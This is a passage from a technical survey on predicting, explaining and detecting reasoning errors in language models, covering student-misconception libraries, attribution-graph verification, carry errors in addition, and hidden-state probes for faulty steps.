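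Chen and colleagues used the library to test nine language models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters. In the main test, a model saw a student's wrong answer to one problem and had to predict the same student's answer to another. For example, a student evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13 by taking the square root of each term separately. The next problem asks for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, and the model should predict that the student will answer 11.

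| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% |
| Predict the student's answer, same type of problem | 56.1% |
| Predict the student's answer, different type of problem | 40.5% |
| Same, after seeing the student's working | 46.5% |
| Predict the answer from a description of the misconception | 32.3% |

The models predicted mistakes much less accurately than they solved problems, and they had particular trouble transferring a mistake to a new type of problem. Current frontier models would probably do better on every task, since the strongest model in the study was an open model with 120 billion parameters.

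Some of the failures may also have come from the task itself. One wrong answer can fit several rules, so even a perfect reasoner would sometimes have to guess. The student's working often removes this ambiguity. For example, two children can both get 35, one by borrowing and writing 12 − 7 = 5, the other by writing 7 − 2 = 5 without borrowing. This may partly explain why seeing the working raised accuracy by 6 points on average, though one of the smaller models did worse with it.

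The low score for descriptions matters for any system that names errors in words. Given a phrase such as "distributes the square root over addition", the model must infer exactly where the faulty operation applies, which a worked example would show. Chen and colleagues add that training teaches models to correct misconceptions, which may make them less likely to imitate one.

### Teaching a model to make students' mistakes

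Liu and colleagues studied what a model needs in order to learn a misconception. They used a separate library of 20 faulty rules for 16 types of linear equation. For example, one rule turns a(bx + c) into abx + c, without multiplying c by a. They first trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to solve the equations with at least 90% accuracy, then trained them on solutions containing misconceptions.

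A model trained on a single misconception learned to reproduce it but also began to make errors on equations where the misconception didn't apply. Adding correct solutions to the training data, in some cases only one for every four faulty ones, largely prevented this. When a model learned ten misconceptions together, its accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helps a model distinguish faulty from correct reasoning. But learning the ten misconceptions took a lot of data. With 80 examples of each, the models reproduced only one of the ten at least 90% of the time.

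The models needed the written steps to learn the misconceptions. Those that saw only the wrong final answers reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. A final answer doesn't show where in the solution the faulty rule applies. A classifier that has to name errors may face the same difficulty if its training labels cover only whole traces. However, the experiment trained models to make errors and did not test whether they could recognise them.

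### Applying these methods to a model's errors

Researchers can more easily design a test that tells two possible bugs apart for a model than for a student. If a model writes 52 − 27 = 35, they can change the numbers in the problem so that the same step requires 83 − 46. An answer of 43 suggests that the model subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, while 47 suggests that it borrows without reducing the tens digit. If the model gets the new subtraction right in every attempt, the original error was probably accidental rather than the result of either bug.

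A classifier also needs an "unknown" category. Suppose that, before seeing any answers, we give Smaller-From-Larger a 30% chance, Borrow-No-Decrement 20% and all other causes 50%, and that each bug always produces its predicted answer, while other causes produce any particular wrong answer 10% of the time. After 52 − 27 = 35, which both bugs predict, the three probabilities are 55%, 36% and 9%. If the next answer is 83 − 46 = 43, the probability of Smaller-From-Larger rises to 98%. If it is 41, neither bug fits and the probability of other causes rises to 100%, but a classifier that had to choose between the two bugs would still name one of them. To learn when to answer "unknown", a classifier needs training examples of errors that don't fit any category, and Mitton and colleagues removed those cases.

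Instability affects how specific the error categories should be, because rollouts from the same prefix may contain different errors. Suppose a model attempts 52 − 27 twenty times from the same prefix and answers 25 twelve times, 35 five times and 30 three times. If the written working shows no borrowing in the eight failed attempts, "fails to borrow" describes all eight, while Smaller-From-Larger describes only the five that answered 35. The broader category is also enough to decide what to correct. A classifier trained to predict the exact bug would have to learn a distinction that may be partly random.

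## Reading the cause of an error from the model's computation

Researchers can look for a model's bugs in its computation as well as in its answers. If they found the same internal fault behind many errors, they could record it in a catalogue like the bug libraries for subtraction. A probe's score can't identify such a fault, because it gives only the probability of an error. Some researchers therefore look for patterns that distinguish the computation behind faulty steps from that behind sound ones. Others start with one familiar mistake, such as a missed carry, and look for its cause inside the model.

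### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. The numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret because a single one may respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP that gives nearly the same output but is easier to interpret. It has many more internal numbers, called features, and nearly all of them are zero for any given token. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, write the calculation as

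f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

output = W₂f + b₂

where x is the input, f is the list of features, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Researchers partly guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. Hu and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether the description could be used to identify other texts that activate it. The descriptions scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the texts that activated a feature most strongly and 0.69 to 0.73 on a random sample of activating texts, where chance is 0.50. So a label such as "multiplication" may fit a feature's strongest activations better than its typical ones.

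An attribution graph maps how the features influenced one another and the next token in a single run of the model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the weight of an edge as the source's activation multiplied by its effect on the target per unit of activation. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to a later feature's input, the edge has a weight of 0.6. These contributions can be added up because the method holds the attention pattern fixed at its values from that run. The graph also has error nodes for what the transcoders fail to reproduce.

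### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, use these graphs to detect faulty steps by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They call the method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). It has four stages:

1. Replace the MLP in every layer with a transcoder. Each has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any token.
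2. Build an attribution graph at the last token of the step, working backward from the most likely next tokens.
3. Keep the parts of the graph that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarise them as a list of statistics. These include the number of active features in each layer, their average activation and how densely they are connected.
4. Feed the statistics to a classifier made of many small decision trees, which outputs the probability that the step is wrong.

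The researchers tested CRV on arithmetic expressions, true-or-false logic expressions and GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. For the first two, they kept a label only if a larger model and a program agreed on it. They also discarded every step after the first error.

| Measure | Arithmetic | Logic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps labelled faulty | 1.2% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| CRV, AUROC | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.702 |
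| Best other method, AUROC | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.626 |
| Linear probe, AUROC | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| CRV, PR-AUC | 0.289 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Sound steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors | 37% | 79% | 80% |

CRV ranks arithmetic steps very well, but errors are so rare that most of its alarms would still be false. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be faulty. To catch 114 of them, CRV would also flag about 3,660 sound steps, or 32 false alarms for every error found. CRV also needs far more computation than other methods because it builds a graph for every step, so Zhao and colleagues present it as a scientific tool rather than a practical verifier.

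Their comparison is probably unfair to probes. On two of the three tasks, the linear probe worked best at layer 0, where a hidden state represents only the token itself, so the probe found almost nothing useful in the model's later computation. Other researchers have had much better results with probes on arithmetic. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) detected errors in three-digit addition with more than 90% accuracy, and their probes also worked well on word problems that need only addition.

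It's also unclear how much of CRV's signal comes from the faulty calculation. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being checked, the AUROC fell to 0.860 on arithmetic but stayed at 0.703 on GSM8K. On GSM8K's word problems, the classifier may mostly be recognising that the next step is difficult.

### Signatures that don't transfer between tasks

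A catalogue would be most useful if the same fault looked the same in every task. To test whether it does, Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on one task and applied it to the others. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of training and test tasks.

| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on logic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
| Logic | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.444 |
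| GSM8K | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.652 | 0.706 |

Two of the transfers were worse than chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures in different tasks involve different patterns of computation. But correct steps probably differ between tasks too. For example, a sentence in a word problem may activate more features than a line of arithmetic, so a classifier trained on one could misjudge the other even if the fault were the same.

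He and colleagues applied the same method to programs written by Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and got an AUROC of 0.799 for Python, 0.722 for C++ and 0.681 for Java. When they trained the classifier on one language and tested it on another, the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.62. They call the signatures universal because these figures beat a baseline based on the model's confidence in its output. But the programming problems were equivalent in all three languages, so the drop suggests that the signatures depend heavily on the form of the text.

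### Correcting a step by changing one feature

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct errors by changing single features, and show two successful cases. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

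In the second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It reached 41 but then subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41. He et al. show one similar correction in code, where suppressing a feature fixed a line that could have made a search program run forever.

These cases show that a single feature can determine what the model writes next. Neither study reports how often the method works or what happens when an unrelated feature is changed. The multiplication feature in the first case is in the last layer, where it can affect little except the choice of the next token. Suppressing it stopped the model from multiplying too early but doesn't explain why the model was about to do so. One multiplication feature was too active in the first case and another was too weak in the second, so a catalogue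 entry would have to specify when such a feature should be active.

Some errors may not have a clear cause in the graph. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a wrong answer to a competition problem. Most of the influence on that answer came from the model's internal biases and the marker at the start of the text, and very little came from the written reasoning. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that produce text by a different method. On questions that require linking several facts, the relevant facts had as much influence on wrong answers as on right ones.

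### Why models get carries wrong

The clearest internal explanations of errors come from studies of addition. People add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model that writes only the answer starts with the leftmost digit and has to predict the carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models predict each carry from only the next column to the right.

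In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they carry into the hundreds whatever the units digits are. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units digits add up to 10 or more. A model that ignores the units has to guess, so it should start its answer with 3 instead of 4 about half the time.

Baeumel and colleagues tested this on sums of two three-digit numbers. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B usually got the first digit right when the tens digits alone determined whether there was a carry. They struggled when the tens digits added up to 9, in which case the carry depends on the units digits. Linear probes applied while the models were producing the first digit gave similar evidence. They predicted the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time at any layer, compared with 10% by chance, but predicted the tens digit notably better.

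The overall accuracy fits the theory less closely than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They predict that 97.4% of first digits will be right, close to Gemma's 97.1% and somewhat above Mistral's 94.6%. But their prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so the prediction should be about 95%. Gemma therefore seems to do somewhat better than guessing on the difficult pairs, those that add up to 9.

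Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models do take the later columns into account, but imprecisely. They define the carry potential Φ of a column as the sum of the next column divided by 10, plus the sum of the one after that divided by 100, and so on. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The correct carry is Φ rounded down, here 1. In their theory, the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds down. If δ is the fractional part of Φ and σ is the size of the noise, the probability of a wrong carry is

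Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

They fitted this formula to the errors of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The best fit, σ ≈ 0.05, explained 80% of the variation in error rates (R² = 0.80). With that much noise, an error is almost impossible at Φ = 1.51 but has a 21% chance at Φ = 1.96, as in 151 + 172 + 173. The formula also predicts which wrong digit the model would write, since rounding up to a carry of 2 would make its answer begin with 5 instead of 4.

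Both theories predict trouble with 147 + 255, where Φ is 1.02, but their predictions differ for 140 + 250. The tens digits again add up to 9, so a model that looks only one column ahead should get the first digit wrong half the time. Under the other theory, Φ is 0.90, and noise with σ = 0.05 would cause an error only about 2% of the time. Both theories could be right, because the two studies used different models.

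Wen and colleagues also found evidence for the noisy carry inside the model. Probes on the last layer predicted the sum of the current column with 98.6% accuracy and the correct carry with 96.8%, but they predicted whether the model's digit was right with only 82.4%. The researchers suggest that the hidden states shift gradually from one carry to the next, with no distinct marker for errors. When they pushed hidden states in the direction of this shift, digits near a boundary changed with a smaller push than digits far from one, though they illustrate this with only four examples.

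They then used two probes to correct the model, one reading the column sum and the other the carry potential, and replaced any digit that was inconsistent with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, barely more than the 89.1% they got by training a probe to read the correct digit directly. Understanding the cause therefore added little to the correction, but it did help locate the weakness. Accuracy reached 96.0% when they supplied the true carry and used the probe only for the column sum, compared with 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum and used the probe only for the carry.

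### Errors in planning and checking

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) is the closest example for reasoning beyond arithmetic. It studies small models trained on synthetic word problems, in which some quantities depend on others and some aren't needed for the answer. Probes could read from the hidden states whether the model treated a quantity as needed and whether it treated it as ready to calculate. The models' mistakes came mainly from wrongly treating a quantity as needed or ready, and probes could detect some of these mistakes before the model wrote its first step. Such a probe can identify the quantity the model is about to calculate by mistake, which is more specific than a warning that the next step may be wrong.

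*The Validation Gap* (2025) reports that models overlook mistakes in written arithmetic because they check a result before the correct one is fully available. They do the checking mainly in their lower and middle layers but most of the calculation in higher ones. Adding activations from the higher layers to the lower ones greatly improved error detection.

### How close this comes to a bug library

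Each bug in a bug library predicts a specific wrong answer. CRV is still far from this, because its statistics describe the overall shape of the computation, so it can predict that a step is wrong but not what the model will write. The explanations of carry errors come much closer, since they predict which sums are risky and which wrong digit will appear.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, measured how many errors such categories can explain in larger models, using only the models' answers. They asked the models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and looked for two kinds of mistake. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. Together these explained 92.4% of errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and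 62.9% by GPT-5. Bie and colleagues counted an error as a close carry if the first wrong digit fitted, which is a looser standard than Brown and VanLehn's digit-for-digit match.

Some misalignment errors have been traced to how models divide numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Close carry errors look more like slips than bugs, because they seem to occur independently at each risky column. If the chance of an error at each risky column is 2%, a sum with 15 such columns comes out right 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵). We can predict where an error might occur and what it would look like, but not whether it will happen. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also treats errors as a failure of precision, in this case in the model's attention to many similar tokens.

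Even a good explanation may apply to only one operation. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested the noisy-carry theory on multiplication by Qwen3.5-2B, and it fitted worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. Instead, 92.7% of the model's wrong tens digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with about 44% by chance. The figure was 69.5% for a smaller model from the same family and no higher than chance for similar-sized Llama and Gemma models. Researchers could use one subtraction library for thousands of children because they were learning similar procedures, but a library for language models might need separate entries for each model and operation.

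## Testing whether a detector finds the faulty step

A detector can score well without finding any faulty steps. Hard problems, long traces and certain datasets contain more errors, so a detector that recognises any of these will beat chance. Researchers can rule out these shortcuts one at a time by holding out whole problems, comparing the detector with others that don't use hidden states, controlling for difficulty and length, checking where it places the error, and testing it on a new kind of problem. Most published detectors have undergone only some of these tests.

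### False alarms when errors are rare

Even a detector that passes all the tests may raise mostly false alarms, because most steps are sound. If a share q of steps is faulty, and the detector flags a share d of faulty steps and a share f of sound ones, then

precision = dq / [dq + f(1 − q)]

Suppose 5% of steps are faulty, and the detector flags 80% of faulty steps and 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged steps are faulty, so its precision is about 30%. To reach 80% precision while still catching 80% of faulty steps, it could flag only about 1% of sound steps.

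The table applies the same detector to error rates that Zhao and colleagues and Ni and colleagues report for two 8-billion-parameter models.

| Task | Faulty steps | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Logic expressions | 0.2% | 2% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 9% |
| Grade-school problems | 6.1% | 34% |
| Meeting planning | 58.8% | 92% |

False alarms also add up over a trace. If each sound step has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, a trace with 29 sound steps has only a 5% chance of having none (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). A system that stopped at every alarm would unnecessarily interrupt the other 95% of these traces. To leave 95% of them uninterrupted, the detector could flag only 0.18% of sound steps. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain traces, so more sound traces would have none and the rest would have several each. The rate per step doesn't determine the share of sound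 traces with at least one false alarm, so researchers should measure that share directly.

Early false alarms also make it harder to locate the error. If the first faulty step is step k, the chance that the first alarm falls on it is 0.8 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, with the same independent rates. This is 72% for an error at step 2, 31% at step 10 and 11% at step 20.

### Separating problems and data sources

Holding out whole problems is the usual first precaution, but it doesn't help if the label depends on which dataset a problem comes from. In an extreme example, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on a 14-billion-parameter model's hidden states to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, with 250 questions from a different dataset for each kind. The probe was 100% accurate. After the researchers removed everything in the hidden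 states that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

They conclude that the probe had detected only the format of the questions. But each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing all average differences between datasets also removed any average differences between kinds of reasoning. Their control would therefore have produced the same result even if the model did represent the kinds of reasoning differently. This design can't distinguish between the two explanations, and no later correction can fix that.

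An error detector has a similar problem if most faulty steps come from a hard dataset and most sound ones from an easy dataset. Researchers can easily solve this by calculating the AUROC separately for each dataset, because every dataset contains both faulty and sound steps.

### Comparing with detectors that see only text

A probe is worth using only if hidden states provide information beyond the text. Subhnil and colleagues tested this with two Qwen3 models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote 144,000 traces for about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. Their main probe is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of all steps so far and predicts whether the final answer will be right. On held-out problems, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. The eleven-feature text classifier, which combined many decision trees, reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger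 one.

The probe's advantage was about 0.035, short of the required 0.05. It would have passed against a weaker linear classifier using the same eleven features, which reached only 0.75 and 0.74 and trailed the probe by more than 0.05 on both models. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states contained information that those features lacked. A text classifier with more features might have captured some of it.

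The evidence that first steps predict failure is also less certain than it appears from the main figures. The probe by Yuan and colleagues has a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84 for its AUROC, so its real advantage over their word-frequency classifier, at 0.59, could be small. The first steps of successful and failed traces didn't differ significantly in length or in how many numbers they contained, but this rules out only the simplest textual cues.

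### A warning system based on visible reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) built a detector that uses only the visible text. They gave five models logic formulas and asked whether any combination of true and false values would satisfy every clause. Keyword rules sorted the sentences of each trace by function, such as planning, assigning a value, checking or backtracking. The detector then measured how repetitive and how varied the sequence of functions was, and how early in the trace the model turned to its final answer.

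They first compared 105 wrong traces by Llama3-8B with correct traces by Qwen3-14B for the same formulas and prompts. The wrong traces were less than half as long and repeated operations more often, and the answer began 77% of the way through them instead of 90%. However, some of these differences reflect how the two models write. The wrong traces were longer than correct traces by Llama3-70B, a model from the same family. They were still slightly more repetitive and less varied, and they contained more backtracking.

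The detector flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the final answer, with a median warning of 23 sentences. For OLMo2-13B it flagged 78.2%, with a median warning of 17.5 sentences. For Llama3-70B it flagged only 35.7%, and the median warning was zero.

These figures mean little without a false alarm rate. A detector that flagged every trace at its first sentence would catch 100% of the wrong ones and give even more warning. Many of the early alarms may well have been false. The detector's AUROC rose above chance only near the end of a trace, but a warning 23 sentences ahead comes before the halfway point of Llama3-8B's wrong traces, which averaged about 40 sentences. Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that a practical evaluation would need false alarm rates, precision and a comparison with simple measures such as length.

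Their results for formulas with no solution show why a detector for unfinished traces should be tested on unfinished traces. The models often claimed that such a formula had a solution. On complete traces, the features separated these wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.91 for three models, even after the researchers removed the features related to the answer. When the researchers used only the sentences before the answer, the AUROC was 0.51 to 0.57.

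The features did help explain the mistake afterward. The models had been trying out possible solutions when they needed to prove that none existed. Prompting Llama3-70B for such a proof corrected 44 of 52 wrong answers, while a general request to try again corrected 6. The proof prompt was longer and more detailed, which may account for part of the difference. The researchers also used a solver to choose which answers to retry.

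### Controlling for difficulty and length

*Too long; didn't solve* (2026) finds that models fail more often on problems with longer statements and longer reference solutions. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports that the length of a model's own solution also reflects a problem's difficulty, even among problems the model solves. A detector can therefore do fairly well just by measuring length.

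Subhnil and colleagues removed the part of their probe's score that they could predict from five variables: trace length, difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 on the smaller model and 0.72 on the larger one, still above chance, so the probe had also learned something beyond these variables.

Controlling for trace length may remove some of the signal the probe is supposed to detect, because a mistake can itself make a trace longer. For example, the model may reach a contradiction and start again. The length of the reference solution is a safer control because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

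### Which failures the probe misses

A probe trained on final answers does not distinguish between kinds of wrong answer, but Subhnil and colleagues identify three. They sampled rollouts from the start of each failed trace and from roughly every second step after that, and measured the fraction that reached the right answer. In a capability gap, this success rate is never above 0.1. In a near miss, it is still above 0.1 at the last point measured, so another attempt from there could succeed. In a single-step failure, it is above 0.1 at some point but drops to 0.1 or lower after a particular step and stays there.

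The table shows how common each kind was and how often the probe missed it. A miss means the probe gave the trace at least a 50% chance of being right. The shares are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures, 4B | Share of failures, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Single-step failure | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
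| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the 50% threshold. About 83% of the larger model's traces were right, so a well-calibrated probe will rarely give a trace less than a 50% chance of being right. At this threshold, the probe missed about 78% of all the larger model's failures. A higher threshold would catch more of them but cause more false alarms.

On the larger model, the probe missed single-step failures 35 percentage points more often than near misses. Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for the success rate at the start, trace length, the position of the answer and difficulty, but 12.5 points remained. On the smaller model, only 3.7 points remained, below the 8-point minimum they had set. One possible explanation is that the probe detects uncertainty between answers, which is still present in a near miss but may be gone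 after a single-step failure because the model has settled on its wrong answer.

A probe can make this mistake less often using the same hidden states. The researchers trained a second probe on those states, using the measured success rates as labels for failed traces. On the larger model, the original probe scored a single-step failure above a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second probe. The two probes also differed in other ways, including whether they could read later steps, so the change of labels may not be the only reason for the improvement.

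Capability gaps and single-step failures call for different responses, because a retry is likely to help only with single-step failures. The original probe missed both about equally often, so the researchers built a classifier that uses transcoder activations from a completed failed trace to tell them apart. Its AUROC was 0.721 on the larger model and 0.667 on the smaller one, compared with 0.666 and 0.618 for the best methods that used no hidden states. The classifier met the required margin of 0.05 over those methods only on the larger model.

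With ordinary hidden states from the same layers, the classifier reached only 0.646 and 0.580, worse than the methods that used none. The transcoder activations contain 40 to 64 times as many numbers, which may explain part of their advantage. The classifier also can't be used until something else has detected that the trace failed.

### Finding the decisive step

To test whether hidden states reveal where a single-step failure happens, Subhnil and colleagues compared several probes with a rule that uses only length. For a trace with L steps, numbered from 0, the rule predicts step

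t = f(L − 1), rounded to the nearest whole number

where f is a single fraction fitted on other problems. If f is 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. This works fairly well because decisive steps tend to come late. On average, half of them come more than 70% of the way through the smaller model's traces and 75% of the way through the larger one's. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the labelled step.

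The main alternative was a pointer probe, a transformer trained to pick the decisive step from the whole completed trace. The value probe instead predicts the success rate at each step, and the researchers infer the decisive step from those predictions. The table shows hit rates averaged over several training runs.

| Probe and model | Failures tested | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% |
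| Pointer probe, 4B, second set of labels | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Value probe, 8B | about 2,900 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% |

No single probe beat the rule in any run. The pointer probe did worse than the rule in all ten runs of the main comparison, five for each of two training settings, and in all five runs with the second set of labels. The researchers did not test a pointer probe on the larger model, so the negative result for that model comes only from the value probe.

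An ensemble that averaged the predictions of five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 5.0. The probes had also been trained to identify the kind of failure, with extra weight on rare kinds. When all kinds had equal weight, the ensemble's advantage was 1.7 points and the confidence interval included zero. This is weak evidence that the hidden states contain information about the faulty step's location beyond what length provides.

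In about a third of the failures, only the probe or only the rule found the decisive step, with each succeeding about equally often. Together with the hit rates, this implies that at least one of them was right in roughly 64% of cases. A method that could select the correct answer each time would do much better than either, though nobody has shown how to build one.

A step's position in the trace can also make a probe seem to react to an error. On the larger model, the original probe's estimated probability that the answer would be right was 3.5 percentage points lower at the decisive step than at the trace's other steps, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in similar positions. Most of the drop therefore came from the step's position.

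Two flaws in the data may have hidden a stronger signal. The labels came from 4 to 16 rollouts at each measured step, and the researchers measured only about 60% of steps. They don't know how high even a perfect detector could score against these labels. A processing error also misplaced the token positions, so the probes read each step's hidden state up to 512 tokens too early.

They think noisy labels matter more, which seems plausible. Each step has at least 400 tokens, so the misplaced reading is usually off by no more than a step or two, and the test already accepts predictions within two steps. Still, a probe could miss a brief signal at the end of a step if it never reads that position. These probes failed to locate the decisive step reliably in this experiment, but a test with better labels and correct reading positions could have a different result.

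### Changing the dataset or the model

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri look for the first reasoning error by tracking how hidden states move from one step to the next. They propose that these states move fairly regularly during sound reasoning and depart suddenly from that pattern at the first mistake. They trained two detectors, which they call a teacher and a student.

The teacher uses the true step labels even at test time, so nobody could use it in practice. It averages the hidden states of a trace's correct steps and measures every step relative to that average. It then keeps the 16 directions that best separate first errors from correct steps, and a small network scores each step by its position and movement along those directions. The student is a recurrent network trained to match both the labels and the teacher's scores from the hidden states alone. It processes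 the trace both forwards and backwards, so it can score only completed traces.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting faulty steps on four datasets. ProcessBench and PRM800K (the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues) contain mathematics, while HaluEval and TruthfulQA test factual accuracy. "Held out" means the detector was trained only on the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Student | Student, held out | Teacher | Teacher, held out |
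|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.678 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.910 | 0.592 |
| PRM800K | 0.913 | 0.998 | 0.513 | 0.985 | 0.690 |
| HaluEval | 0.786 | 0.884 | 0.583 | 0.940 | 0.867 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.900 | 0.965 | 0.514 | 0.960 | 0.913 |

The student fell close to chance on three of the four held-out datasets. Its accuracy at finding the first error on PRM800K dropped from 92.9% to 9.7%. Even when trained and tested on ProcessBench, it found the first error in only 34.4% of traces, compared with 46.3% for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token. The student found fewer first errors than this measure despite having a higher AUROC on the same dataset, 0.750 against 0.571.

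The student also failed on other models, with an AUROC of about 0.94 on the model it was trained on but between 0.33 and 0.59 on two others. This is less of a concern, since each model normally needs its own probe. A change of subject is harder to avoid, because users can ask a model about anything.

Alvarez and Baheri describe the teacher as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states. It transferred well between models, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 for every pair, which they take as evidence of a common pattern behind reasoning errors. But the labels would give the teacher an advantage even if the hidden states were pure noise. The centre is the average of the sound steps, so it tends to lie closer to them than to a faulty step. In a trace with three sound steps, a faulty step's average squared distance from the centre would be twice that of a sound step (4/3 against 2/3 of the noise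 variance). This advantage exists in every model, so it may explain some of the teacher's stability across models.

The student's near-perfect score on PRM800K may also simply reflect where the faulty step appears. Lightman and colleagues' annotators stopped at the first mistake in most of these solutions. If the traces end there, the faulty step is always the last one, and a network that reads in both directions can detect which step is last. A comparison with a detector that uses only each step's position would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

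For such a detector to work, according to the paper's theory, the first error must move the hidden state further than the ordinary variation among sound steps. The theory's guarantee weakens with each sound step before the error, because each could cause a false alarm. That margin may not hold on a different dataset. Even so, the probe that Ni and colleagues trained only on mathematics beat the PRMs at finding faulty steps in planning tasks.

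### Why simple probes do well in some studies and not others

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.56 at detecting faulty steps. The linear probe in *Where Does Reasoning Break?* reached 0.68 to 0.91, and other simple probes have scored above 0.8. Four differences between the studies probably contributed to this gap.

The most important difference between these studies may be their labels. Zhao and colleagues discarded every step after the first error because most disagreements between annotators were about those steps. Their probes therefore had to separate the first faulty step from sound ones. Alvarez and Baheri count all later steps as faulty. Those steps may contain visible consequences of the mistake, such as an impossible number or an attempt to go back, which a probe can detect without recognising the mistake itself. Late steps are also more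 often labelled faulty under this rule, so a step's position alone helps predict its label. Subhnil and colleagues' probes predict whether the whole trace will fail.

The share of faulty steps doesn't affect AUROC directly, but it limits how many errors a probe can learn from. Zhao and colleagues had about 250 faulty steps in the logic task, 1,900 in arithmetic and 580 in the word problems, including those they set aside for testing. A linear probe on their model has 4,096 weights. The streaming study by Lu and colleagues had tens of thousands of faulty steps.

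The tasks also involve different kinds of error. Sun and colleagues showed that probes can detect wrong sums in three-digit addition. But Zhao and colleagues corrected a multiplication that was done too early, and its result, 7 × 14 = 98, is right, so a probe that detects wrong results would miss the error. The steps in these synthetic tasks also look very similar, which leaves a probe few clues about difficulty or topic.

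Pooling, or how a probe combines the tokens of a step, is probably a smaller factor. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the step's tokens, which can obscure a single wrong number. But using only the last token worked slightly worse, and Alvarez and Baheri's much more successful linear probe also used a plain average. A network that processes the tokens before averaging them, as in ReProbe, can give an important token more influence.

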